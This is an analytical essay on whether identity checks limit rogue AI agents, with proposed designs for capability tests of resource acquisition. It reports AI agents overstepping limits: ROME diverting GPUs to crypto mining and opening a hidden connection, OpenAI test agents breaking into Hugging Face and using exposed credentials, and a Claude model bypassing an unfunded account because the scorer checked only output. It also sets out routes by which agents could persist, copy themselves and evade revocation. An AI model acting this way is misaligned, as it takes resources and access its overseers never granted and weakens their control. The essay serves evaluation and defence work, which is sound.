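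In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes doubted that such difficulties would decisively prevent rogue agents from multiplying to a very large scale. They accepted that agents without legal legitimacy might find it harder to buy advanced processors, but thought these agents might raise money through online fraud. With that money, the agents could probably get past basic customer checks by acting through companies, or they could buy consumer hardware instead.

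Both routes eventually involve people. A company's registration has somebody's name on it, real or invented. A graphics card from a shop needs a delivery address and a person to plug it in. An agent with enough money could hire people to do these things, but it would depend on a human-assisted pathway, in which a person, knowingly or not, completes the steps the agent cannot. The METR argument is therefore most convincing if rogue agents can find plenty of workers who don't ask questions.

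The three authors disagreed about how seriously to take the threat as a whole, and METR gave rogue replication a lower priority as a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer should have stronger safeguards in place). That decision doesn't show that identity checks would work, because an organisation can lower the priority of one danger when it considers others more pressing.

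At the $150 advertised on RentAHuman for a verified financial account, an agent with $200 would spend three-quarters of its money on one account and couldn't replace it if it were suspended. An agent that took in $100,000 a month could buy 50 accounts for $7,500, if that many people were willing to sell. The cost of getting past identity checks is therefore hardest on a poor agent that is trying to grow. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes were considering agents that could already make a lot of money, so their conclusion can hold even if identity checks stop many weaker agents first.

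### An agent that exceeds its instructions

An agent with an honest principal already has most of what the stranded copy lacks. Joan gave her agent a cloud key so that it could sort her receipts. If it uses the key to rent servers for its own purposes, the provider sees only valid requests from an account in good standing. The agent will stop only if Joan refuses an approval it needs, someone notices what it is doing, or she or the provider revokes the key.

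One documented example is ROME, an agent that research teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built for long tasks in real software environments (*Let It Flow*, 2025). They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. During this training, ROME diverted graphics processors from its assigned work to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside server. Nobody had told it to do either, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

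ROME didn't need to rent processors because its developers had already given it some. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged policy violations, unusual traffic and patterns typical of mining. The researchers at first took the activity for an ordinary break-in by an outsider, which was reasonable because a human intruder seeking free computing power would have produced much the same alerts.

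The case is good evidence that an agent can misuse resources without meeting any identity check, but weaker evidence that monitoring will usually catch such misuse. Cloud providers have looked for cryptocurrency mining for years because human thieves do it so often, whereas an agent that used the same processors to run copies of itself might look like any other customer with an AI workload. The published accounts also seem to come from one source, the researchers' own disclosure. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, adds an AI-generated summary but no independent investigation.

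ROME was an experimental model in training, but an ordinary assistant can also go too far with an ordinary request. In August 2026 an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the result Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The man was a willing principal for the booking, but a booking request doesn't authorize a hack.

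Something similar may be happening at banks. On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some seemed to be acting beyond their instructions. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* summarises the report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. In some cases customers had supplied the login details themselves.

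Reuters confirmed through its own sources that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions came only from Axios, as IBTimes UK points out. Morgan Stanley denied having seen any rogue agents.

The denial is consistent with the rest of the report. Morgan Stanley may have fewer customers who use agents, it may have missed some rogue agents, or its spokesperson may have meant something narrower by "rogue". Banks also can't easily tell whether an agent is doing what its user asked, because they don't see its instructions. If an agent moves $3,000 from Joan's checking account to her savings account, she may have asked for the transfer or only for a summary of her spending.

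According to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, banks now seem to worry mostly about agents that customers themselves set to work, and less about a rogue AI with no owner looking for weaknesses in their systems.

Requiring a principal's approval can stop an agent, but this depends on what the principal understands about the request. Joan can refuse to give her fingerprint for an $8,000 wire to an unfamiliar company, but she is more likely to agree if the agent has just told her that the payment settles a supplier's invoice. The check works best when the bank itself shows her the recipient and the amount, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

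Revocation is the remaining safeguard. TechRadar reports that banks are preparing to shut down customers' accounts quickly after unwanted access and restore them afterwards. Joan might lose the use of her checking account for a day while the bank removed the agent, which would be a nuisance if her rent were due. But a bank that can't tell the agent's session from hers may have no gentler option.

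### Credentials that the agent finds

An agent can also use the accounts of someone who never gave it access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later admitted that "in a small number of cases" the agents had also found publicly exposed credentials and used them on other services. They entered four accounts on four services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the services but said it would notify their owners. Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agents had accessed its systems too.

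The agents didn't have to repeat any checks that the services had once required of the four accounts' owners. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) confirms that the credentials were publicly exposed, so a person who found them could also have used them.

The agents got much further at Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also breached OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. A careful company would replace every secret, whether or not the agents had used it. At five minutes each, this would take a person about 80 hours. Software can speed this up, but someone still has to find the programs that stop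 working when their credentials change.

The agents also worked quickly. Hugging Face's analysis recovered about 17,600 automated actions. The Decoder reports that the campaign lasted two and a half days, while Dubach, who covers the incident on his personal website, says it lasted roughly four and a half. They may be counting from different starting points. Depending on which length is right, the agents averaged between about 160 and 290 actions an hour, and could have taken that many more while a security team spent an hour revoking a credential.

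The incident shows that agents can enter accounts without anybody's help, but it doesn't show that they could have supported themselves afterwards. They ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense, as part of a test. METR's own investigation in August concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They didn't need to pay for a server or keep an account open for months. OpenAI could also end the incident by stopping the agents, which would not be possible if they ran on hardware that no responsible company controlled.

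None of the reports describes an agent with stolen credentials getting past a bank's step-up check, and a check on the person could be a real obstacle in such cases. For example, an agent might find Joan's banking password in a file she once put online by mistake. It logs in and tries to send money, and the bank sends a prompt to Joan's phone asking for her fingerprint. Joan knows nothing about the payment, so she has a much better reason to refuse than if her own assistant had started it.

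In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. Because three developers have admitted this, the July incident is less likely to have been peculiar to one company's model. It is still unclear how often an agent would do the same thing outside a hacking test.

### Rogue agents inside AI companies

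An agent that works inside an AI company may have even less need for an identity. The company gives it computing power, a model to run on and permission to change software, all for legitimate work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examined whether such agents could go beyond that work.

METR asked whether the companies' internal agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). METR tested each company's most capable internal models at the time, read their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces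 while it works through a problem), and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them.

It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them withstand serious security and monitoring measures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the possible deployment as "minimal".

A small deployment of this kind would not face identity checks while it used the company's processors under the company's own accounts, because no bank or cloud provider would have any reason to ask who the agents were. The agents might face checks later if they tried to protect themselves by moving somewhere the company couldn't switch them off, since they would then need outside servers and a way to pay for them. METR's doubts about robustness concerned the companies' own defences, so the finding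 doesn't show how much an outside identity check would add.

The word "plausibly" matters in METR's conclusion because the study did not find a rogue deployment in progress. The study's independence was also limited. Any company could have left the pilot without the public learning of it, and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR acknowledges that wanting to keep good relationships with the companies affected some of its judgements, and that it sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These arrangements would be more likely to keep a worrying fact out of the report than to result in a false one. But the companies had no right to approve the report, which is an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

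The assessment covers four weeks that ended on 16 March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months as capabilities improved, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. The July incident happened after the assessment and before the planned repeat. Agents that can read 956 of their own developer's secrets have more resources than a reader might infer from METR's cautious wording about March.

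### Agents that keep going on rented models

People who worry about rogue AI have often pictured a model copying its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to a computer outside its developer's control. This is difficult for current models, partly because the files are so large. *Personality self-replicators* describes an easier way for an agent to persist. An OpenClaw agent can copy the text files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents to a new server and keep paying a commercial provider for access to the same model. These files total about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's weights can take up a terabyte, roughly 20 million times as much.

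In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials at the cloud company DigitalOcean to create a server, installs the free OpenClaw software, copies its files across and starts the new instance. By morning there are two agents with the same personality and much the same goals. Alice asked for this, but the agent would need no further identity to follow the same steps unasked, using the same credentials.

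If Alice finds the second server, she can delete it because it is on her account. She can no longer do this once a copy has moved to a host where she isn't the customer. The copy then has to find hosting, model access and money for itself, like the stranded copy of Joan's invoice agent.

Shutting down such a copy could be easy or very difficult. The hosting company could switch off its server, which works well if the host is ordinary and the agent is easy to find. The model provider could refuse its requests, although the agent might disguise them or switch to another model, including an open-weight one that somebody runs privately. Banks and card companies could cut off its funds, but many of these agents would probably use cryptocurrency. Someone might also be able to disable the agent through a flaw in its software, at least until its developers fixed the flaw. But someone would first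 have to notice the copy, which from outside looks like any small web application that sends requests to a language model.

Identity checks could make two of these methods more effective. The post suggests that financial services consider when signs of an agent should trigger stricter KYC checks. A model provider that knew who its customers were could also close every account a person held, so an agent refused on one of Joan's accounts couldn't continue through another. But an agent with a verified customer's key would still avoid the provider's check.

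The author considers this a smaller threat than a model that escapes with its weights, and compares it to computer viruses, which waste people's money and time without endangering civilisation. Unlike viruses, these agents can adapt. Their files change as they are copied, and the versions best at surviving and spreading become more common. The author speculates that any versions better at finding hosts that don't ask for identification would be the ones to survive. Humans might also help the agents for money or out of ideology. The post mentions one developer who wanted to create self-replicating agents and release them.

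Before the post, the UK AI Security Institute had included agents of this type, labelled "API only", in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in April 2025.

### How long borrowed access lasts

A rogue agent doesn't need its own identity as long as it can use someone else's accounts. It faces identity checks when it has to move to other accounts, because the owner revokes the credential, the money runs out, or the agent needs something those accounts don't provide, such as a larger quota. The claim that identity checks mainly constrain rogue agents therefore holds only when those agents have to move, and its practical importance depends on how often that happens.

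Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue agent finds a usable account every five days on average, and that each account works for 20 days before someone revokes access. The agent will have an average of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 working accounts at any time. If it finds accounts at random times, the chance that it has none at a given moment is e⁻⁴, or about 2%.

| A new account every | Each account lasts | Average number in use | Chance of having none |
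|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 days | 4 | 2% |
| 5 days | 2 days | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50 days | 20 days | 0.4 | 67% |

In the second row, owners revoke access ten times faster. In the third, stricter identity checks and better-kept passwords make new accounts ten times harder to get. Both changes have the same effect, so fast revocation can make up for a weak identity check, and vice versa. An agent that runs entirely on such accounts is in more danger than the last column suggests, because it would stop permanently the first time it had none, unable to search for more.

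The calculation treats the accounts as independent, but real accounts often aren't. An agent that gets into Joan's email may be able to reset the passwords of several other accounts in an afternoon. If Joan discovers the break-in, she may also change all those passwords in an evening.

A population of self-copying agents grows if each copy sets up more than one other, on average, before it loses its access. If access lasts 20 days, one new copy every 15 days is enough, but if it lasts two days, each copy must produce more than one in that time. Quick revocation might therefore keep the population from growing, even if it is far from perfect.

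Real figures are scarce. The key that an attacker stole from METR in March worked for about three weeks, but the thief was presumably a person and METR had unusual reasons not to notice. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI took this long despite having every means of observing the agents.

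These cases may also be unrepresentative, because people can report only the agents they catch. Rogue access that ends within minutes, when a bank's software rejects a strange login, would rarely make the news, and access that lasts for years may not have been noticed yet. Researchers would get better evidence by tracking ordinary accounts over a fixed period and recording when an agent first got in, when someone noticed, and when its access stopped.

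It would also help to know what agents do after someone revokes their access. An agent that loses Joan's cloud key might report an error and wait for her, look for another key, or try to open an account in an invented name. Only the last would test the identity barrier, and the known incidents include no clear example of a rogue agent being forced to attempt it.

Banks and brokerages could supply some of the missing figures. According to Gulf News, Charles Schwab's chief executive receives a daily report on how many agents the company has blocked. For each agent that got in, Schwab could also record the time between its first login and when the company blocked it.

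## How a capability assessment should treat identity

AI developers and government institutes run capability assessments to find out whether a model could do something dangerous. They often test resource acquisition, the ability to obtain money, computing power and accounts, because an agent needs these to do much harm on its own. An assessment goes wrong if it reports one result for resource acquisition and lets a failure at the know-your-customer (KYC) check lower the risk estimate for every threat model. That failure matters a great deal when an agent has nobody's accounts to use, but hardly matters when the person it acts for will show her own driving licence.

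### One task with four answers

Suppose a tester asks an agent to rent a server and keep it running for a month. All the probabilities in this example are invented. The agent first has to raise money, which it manages with probability 0.5. It then needs an account with a cloud provider that checks identity. Once it has the account, it rents the server with probability 0.9 and keeps it paid for and working all month with probability 0.6. The chance of completing every step except the identity check is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27.

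An agent with no principal passes the identity check with probability 0.04. The other steps together have probability 0.27, so the agent's chance of completing the whole path is 0.27 × 0.04, or about 0.011. If Joan Pruitt knows the aim and consents, she opens the account herself. The identity step is then certain, and the same model's chance of completing the path is 0.27, which is 25 times as high. If she also pays for the server, the funding step is certain too, and the chance rises to 0.54.

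Now suppose Joan only asked for help with her receipts, and the agent exceeds its instructions. It already has an account, but it must keep its access for long enough. If the probability that it does is 0.2, the probability of the whole path is 0.054.

An agent with no principal may have a second route, such as a small hosting company that asks for no documents. If this route works with probability 0.1, independently of the first, both routes fail with probability 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864. The agent then gets access with probability 0.136 and completes the path with probability 0.037.

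| Situation | Access step | Whole path |
|---|---|---|
| No principal, one route | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| No principal, two independent routes | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | 0.2 | 0.054 |
| Consenting principal | 1 | 0.27 |

A developer who looked only at the first row could also miss progress from one model to the next. If a new model raised the upkeep step from 0.6 to 0.9, the first row would rise only from 0.011 to 0.016, while the last row would rise from 0.27 to 0.405.

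The second route is realistic because anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can start making transactions on a blockchain (*The Agent Economy*, 2026). The agent would still need somebody to pay it and a host that accepts cryptocurrency.

The figure of 0.136 is correct only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. They may well fail together, for example if both companies block the agent's internet address. If the first route worked only when the second did, the probability would be 0.1 for the access step and 0.027 for the path. If the two never worked in the same run, the figures would be 0.14 and 0.038, so dependence between the routes makes only a modest difference in this example.

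Dependence between the steps could matter more. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one holds for agents that have completed the earlier steps. The tester may have measured the 0.9 probability of renting a machine on an established account, but an agent that has just opened an account with doubtful documents may have no quota for the machine it wants. If that agent's probability of renting were 0.3, the first row would fall from 0.011 to 0.0036.

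The error can also go the other way. Suppose half of the test environments are easy, with funding and upkeep both at 0.9, and half are hard, with funding at 0.1 and upkeep at 0.3. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6. But with a consenting principal, the agent would complete the path in about 38% of runs, not 27%, because it tends to succeed at both steps in the same environments. A tester should therefore run some attempts from start to finish as well as measure each step separately.

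Even if accurate, 0.27 measures only capability with help, which is how often the agent succeeds when Joan completes the identity step and leaves the rest to the agent. The risk the agent adds is the difference between that figure and her chance of success if she tried to rent the server herself. If she has never run a server and would succeed alone with probability 0.05, the agent adds 0.22. A systems administrator who would succeed alone with probability 0.9 would not be more likely to succeed by leaving the job to the agent, though he might save time. To measure the added risk, testers need people who attempt the same task without the agent.

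OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which capabilities need safeguards, includes a similar comparison. One of its criteria for tracking a capability closely is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not already cause it at the same scale and cost using tools such as those available in 2021. Renting one server would fail that test because many people did it in 2021. A fraud that needs 200 believable accounts might pass if one person could not have run them all without an agent.

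The 0.054 describes what happens once an agent has exceeded its instructions, not how often agents do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some evidence on frequency. The company's monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and together they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. But a long task can involve many completions, so the rate per task could be a good deal higher.

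### Setting up the test

A tester should start by naming the threat model, because it shapes much of the design, including which version of the model to test. For misuse, the tester needs a version that rarely refuses, since a determined person may find a way round refusals. OpenAI calls for such a version in its evaluations of closely tracked capabilities, and Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. For an agent that exceeds its instructions, the released version is more informative, because the tester also needs to know whether the agent would do so at all.

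The tester then has to specify who the principal is and what she knows. Somebody plays Joan and follows a script. If she has consented to the aim, she approves every request. If the agent is exceeding its instructions, she approves only what she would expect, perhaps a $20 charge for sorting receipts but not the rental of eight graphics processors. If someone has stolen her credentials, she refuses every prompt and reports the theft when she notices it. A helper who doesn't know the aim might cooperate twice and then start asking questions. Without a script, the researcher on duty will decide how to respond, and a researcher who wants the run to finish may be more helpful than a real account holder.

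Testers should next list everything the agent receives. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a "Know Your Agent" checklist for companies that deal with agents, and testers could borrow much of it. The checklist covers the agent's accounts, wallets, keys, permissions and spending limits, the legal person behind it, and who can pause it or revoke its authority. Testers should also list things that do not look like credentials, such as a browser that is already logged in, an inbox that receives password resets, or an old cloud account with a large quota.

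The agent then attempts the same task under three conditions:

| Condition | What the tester supplies | Threat model that the result informs |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | A computer connected to simulated services | An agent with no principal and nobody's accounts |
| Limited credentials | A cloud key that can start one small server, with a hard limit of $50 | An agent that exceeds the instructions of a careful principal |
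| Broad credentials | A cloud key that can start any server and create new keys, a debit card, and access to email and text messages | Misuse, if the account holder approves everything; an agent exceeding its instructions or using stolen accounts, if she does not |

The tester should keep the model, its software, the time allowed and the wording of the task the same within each comparison. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a change in the score came from the credentials. When comparing limited with broad credentials, the tester should also keep the account holder's script the same. The tester can then change the script while keeping the credentials fixed.

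Anthropic used a similar design for a biology task. AI models had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. They could only reason about the problem in one condition, had a ready-made protein model in another, and had data to train their own in a third. Each AI model made eight attempts per condition. Comparing the results shows how much the supplied tools helped, and a tester could vary access to a bank login or a cloud key in the same way.

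A finding that "the model failed KYC" is weak if it rests on ten attempts, the number of times the UK AI Security Institute normally repeats each task for each model. An agent that passes an identity check with probability 0.04 has a 66% chance of failing all ten times. An agent that passes with probability 0.26 would also fail all ten about one time in 20, so ten failures don't confidently rule out a rate that high. With 0.26 in place of 0.04, the first row of the worked example would be 0.07, more than six times the original figure.

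### People, revocation and simulated services

For every human action during a run, testers should log what the person did, how long it took, whether they knew the aim, and whether the step required a legal identity. In an early GPT-4 test, an agent hired a worker through TaskRabbit, but a researcher typed and clicked for the agent and gave it a hint. Readers can judge that result because the evaluators published those details.

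The services' own records are not enough to establish who acted. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a proposal for verifying AI agents, points out that a person, a simple script and an agent can all hold identical OAuth tokens. The tester therefore has to record who acted, both on the agent's computer and at the desk of whoever is playing Joan.

The log should include any people the agent recruits. On the marketplace RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found seven software and design jobs that an assistant had apparently posted from inside a code editor, possibly without the developer knowing. Another system sent verification tasks to people and automatically fed their answers back into its software. If an agent recruited people in a similar way on a simulated marketplace and the tester did not log it, the assessment would credit the agent with work that someone else did.

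Revocation should be tested separately. In some runs, the person playing Joan should withdraw the agent's credential halfway through the month. The tester then records how long the credential keeps working and what the agent does next. The known incidents show little about this, so even a small test would be useful.

The tester should also check what the agent acquired before it lost access, since servers and accounts can outlast the key used to create them. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating permission to buy a resource from permission to use it, with another check before the resource becomes active. In a demonstration with five kinds of resource, the software allowed all 20 harmless sequences to finish and stopped all 40 unsafe ones, 25 of them at activation. This is a good sign for the design, although a capable agent might try a sequence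 the designers had not considered.

An assessment can test for this problem without adopting the remedy. If Joan deletes the agent's key on day 15 and the agent's server is still running on day 30, the tester should count the task as completed, even though the provider rejected every request the agent made with the deleted key.

All of these tests should use simulated services and test accounts. In a test against real companies, an agent might submit false documents to a bank or use a stranger's password. Agents have also gone beyond the intended limits of recent tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cyber testing. On 1 October 2026 the institute described changes it had made to secure its test environment and acknowledged that work remained.

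Testers can still give agents accounts and money in a simulation, without exposing anyone's real account. *Asking agents to make money to survive*, an informal experiment by Inverted Passion, gave agents in a simulated world a mailbox, a Bitcoin wallet, a budget and instructions to make money by any means necessary. The main experiment had only two runs, too few to support a success rate.

The main drawback of a simulated identity check is that it may be easier or harder than a real one. Models may also behave differently if they detect the simulation. The UK AI Security Institute analysed more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found a few cases in which a model detected that it was being evaluated and changed its behaviour. A bank or cloud provider could help by running its real verification software for these tests in a closed environment, with invented customers so that no real ones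 are at risk.

The assessment should state which threat model each result informs. An invented entry might read: "With broad credentials and an account holder who approved every request, the agent kept a server for a month in 27 of 100 runs. The account holder spent an average of 11 minutes helping. This result concerns misuse and does not show what the agent could do alone." The result without credentials would go in a separate entry, because an average of the two would not describe either situation.

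### Current practice

Developers and testing institutes already do parts of this assessment. The UK AI Security Institute includes passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks and buying computing power in its tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Neither figure separates results for agents that have a person's accounts from results for agents that have none.

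The institute also reports results by stage, which are more useful here. The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto the computers and keeping their access. If this held outside the tests, those later stages might limit an agent more than identity checks do. But the results are over a year old.

OpenAI's framework includes acquiring resources in a category called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers a model that causes severe harm "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". An identity check matters far more when the model acts on its own initiative than when someone instructs it. OpenAI already plans separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models, and it could also separate the two cases when it measures the capability.

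Autonomous replication is also only a "Research Category" in the framework. OpenAI is still working out the threat model and how to measure the capability, so it has not set the kind of threshold it uses for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The policy may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

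In a more recent document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI treats access as separate from ability. The company says it evaluates at each stage of development whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Testing the same model under several credential conditions would provide measurements for that judgement.

Anthropic also considers access when it defines its threat models. One of the two autonomy threat models in the Opus 5 system card concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and conceal what they do. The other concerns AI that speeds up research. The card's table of contents has no heading for resource acquisition, although a test under another heading could involve it.

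In a separate risk assessment that covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered each pathway to danger individually, including a model that copies itself out of the company and operates autonomously, and a rogue deployment that persists inside the company. An assessment built this way can give the identity check more weight for a model that escapes than for one that stays inside.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a METR experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. Four runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail all four one time in 16. But the result does suggest that the agent needed more than money and internet access to succeed.

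In another METR case, Claude Opus 4.6 had a password for an account through which it was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer would check only its output, then searched online for a free AI model and used it. If the testers had recorded only whether the supplied account gave access to a model, they would have missed that Opus got access to one another way.

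METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on a scale of "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. One of its examples is acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Testers could apply the same scale to what an agent does after someone revokes its access.

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They plan to study alignment, monitoring and whether models could covertly work against their developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators may receive training and evaluation data, technical documentation and unreleased models. With that access, they could also check which accounts OpenAI's testers supplied and who approved the agents' requests, even if the company's published results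 leave this out.

### Is a test with credentials too easy?

A sceptic could say that a tester who supplies a valid key and a funded account has removed the hard part. If the agent then rents a server, it has shown only that it can use a cloud provider's ordinary software, which a short script can also do.

Giving an agent a person's credentials removes only some of the difficulty. In the worked example, an agent with a consenting principal still fails 73% of the time, and the $5,000 experiment suggests that real agents can fail even when they have money. Supplying credentials is also realistic. 80,000 Hours reports that most people who use agents at technology companies let them inherit all of the user's permissions and act without asking. A test that forbids this would leave out one of the most common ways people use agents.

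An agent that starts with a person's cloud key is using that person's access, and an assessment should not credit it with acquiring that access. A test that requires the agent to keep a server running for a month could also become too easy to distinguish one model from another. If every new model passed, testers could extend the period to a year, revoke credentials more often or make the agent earn the running costs.

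Testers should also keep the condition without credentials. Of the three conditions, only this one shows what an agent could do with no principal and no usable accounts. It also provides the baseline for measuring how much the credentials contributed. A sharp rise in the success rate at the identity check in this condition would also matter for misuse, because the agent could then supply false identities.

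Identity checks may change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that online platforms will rely less on obstacles that agents can get past automatically, and more on "verification gates" that they cannot pass, such as proof that the user is a person. If that happens, the 0.04 in the worked example could fall even as models improve. Developers would find out only by repeating the test, preferably with an updated version of the simulated check.

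Any procedure that starts by naming threat models can also miss threats that nobody thought of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi considers it "doomed" to defend only against moves one can lay out in detail, especially when the concern is autonomous replication. In the worked example, a tester who thought of only one route would report 0.011 when the true figure was 0.037. METR's analysis of rogue replication gives some idea of how many routes there could be.

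A threat model specifies who is helping the agent, but it doesn't have to specify how the agent does the task. Some runs should give the agent only the goal and let it choose a route through the simulated services. If it succeeds by a route that nobody had listed, the tester can add that route to the access step and run the test again. These runs won't find a route through a service that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI already treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may later do, and testers would be wise to treat a score from a run without credentials the same way.
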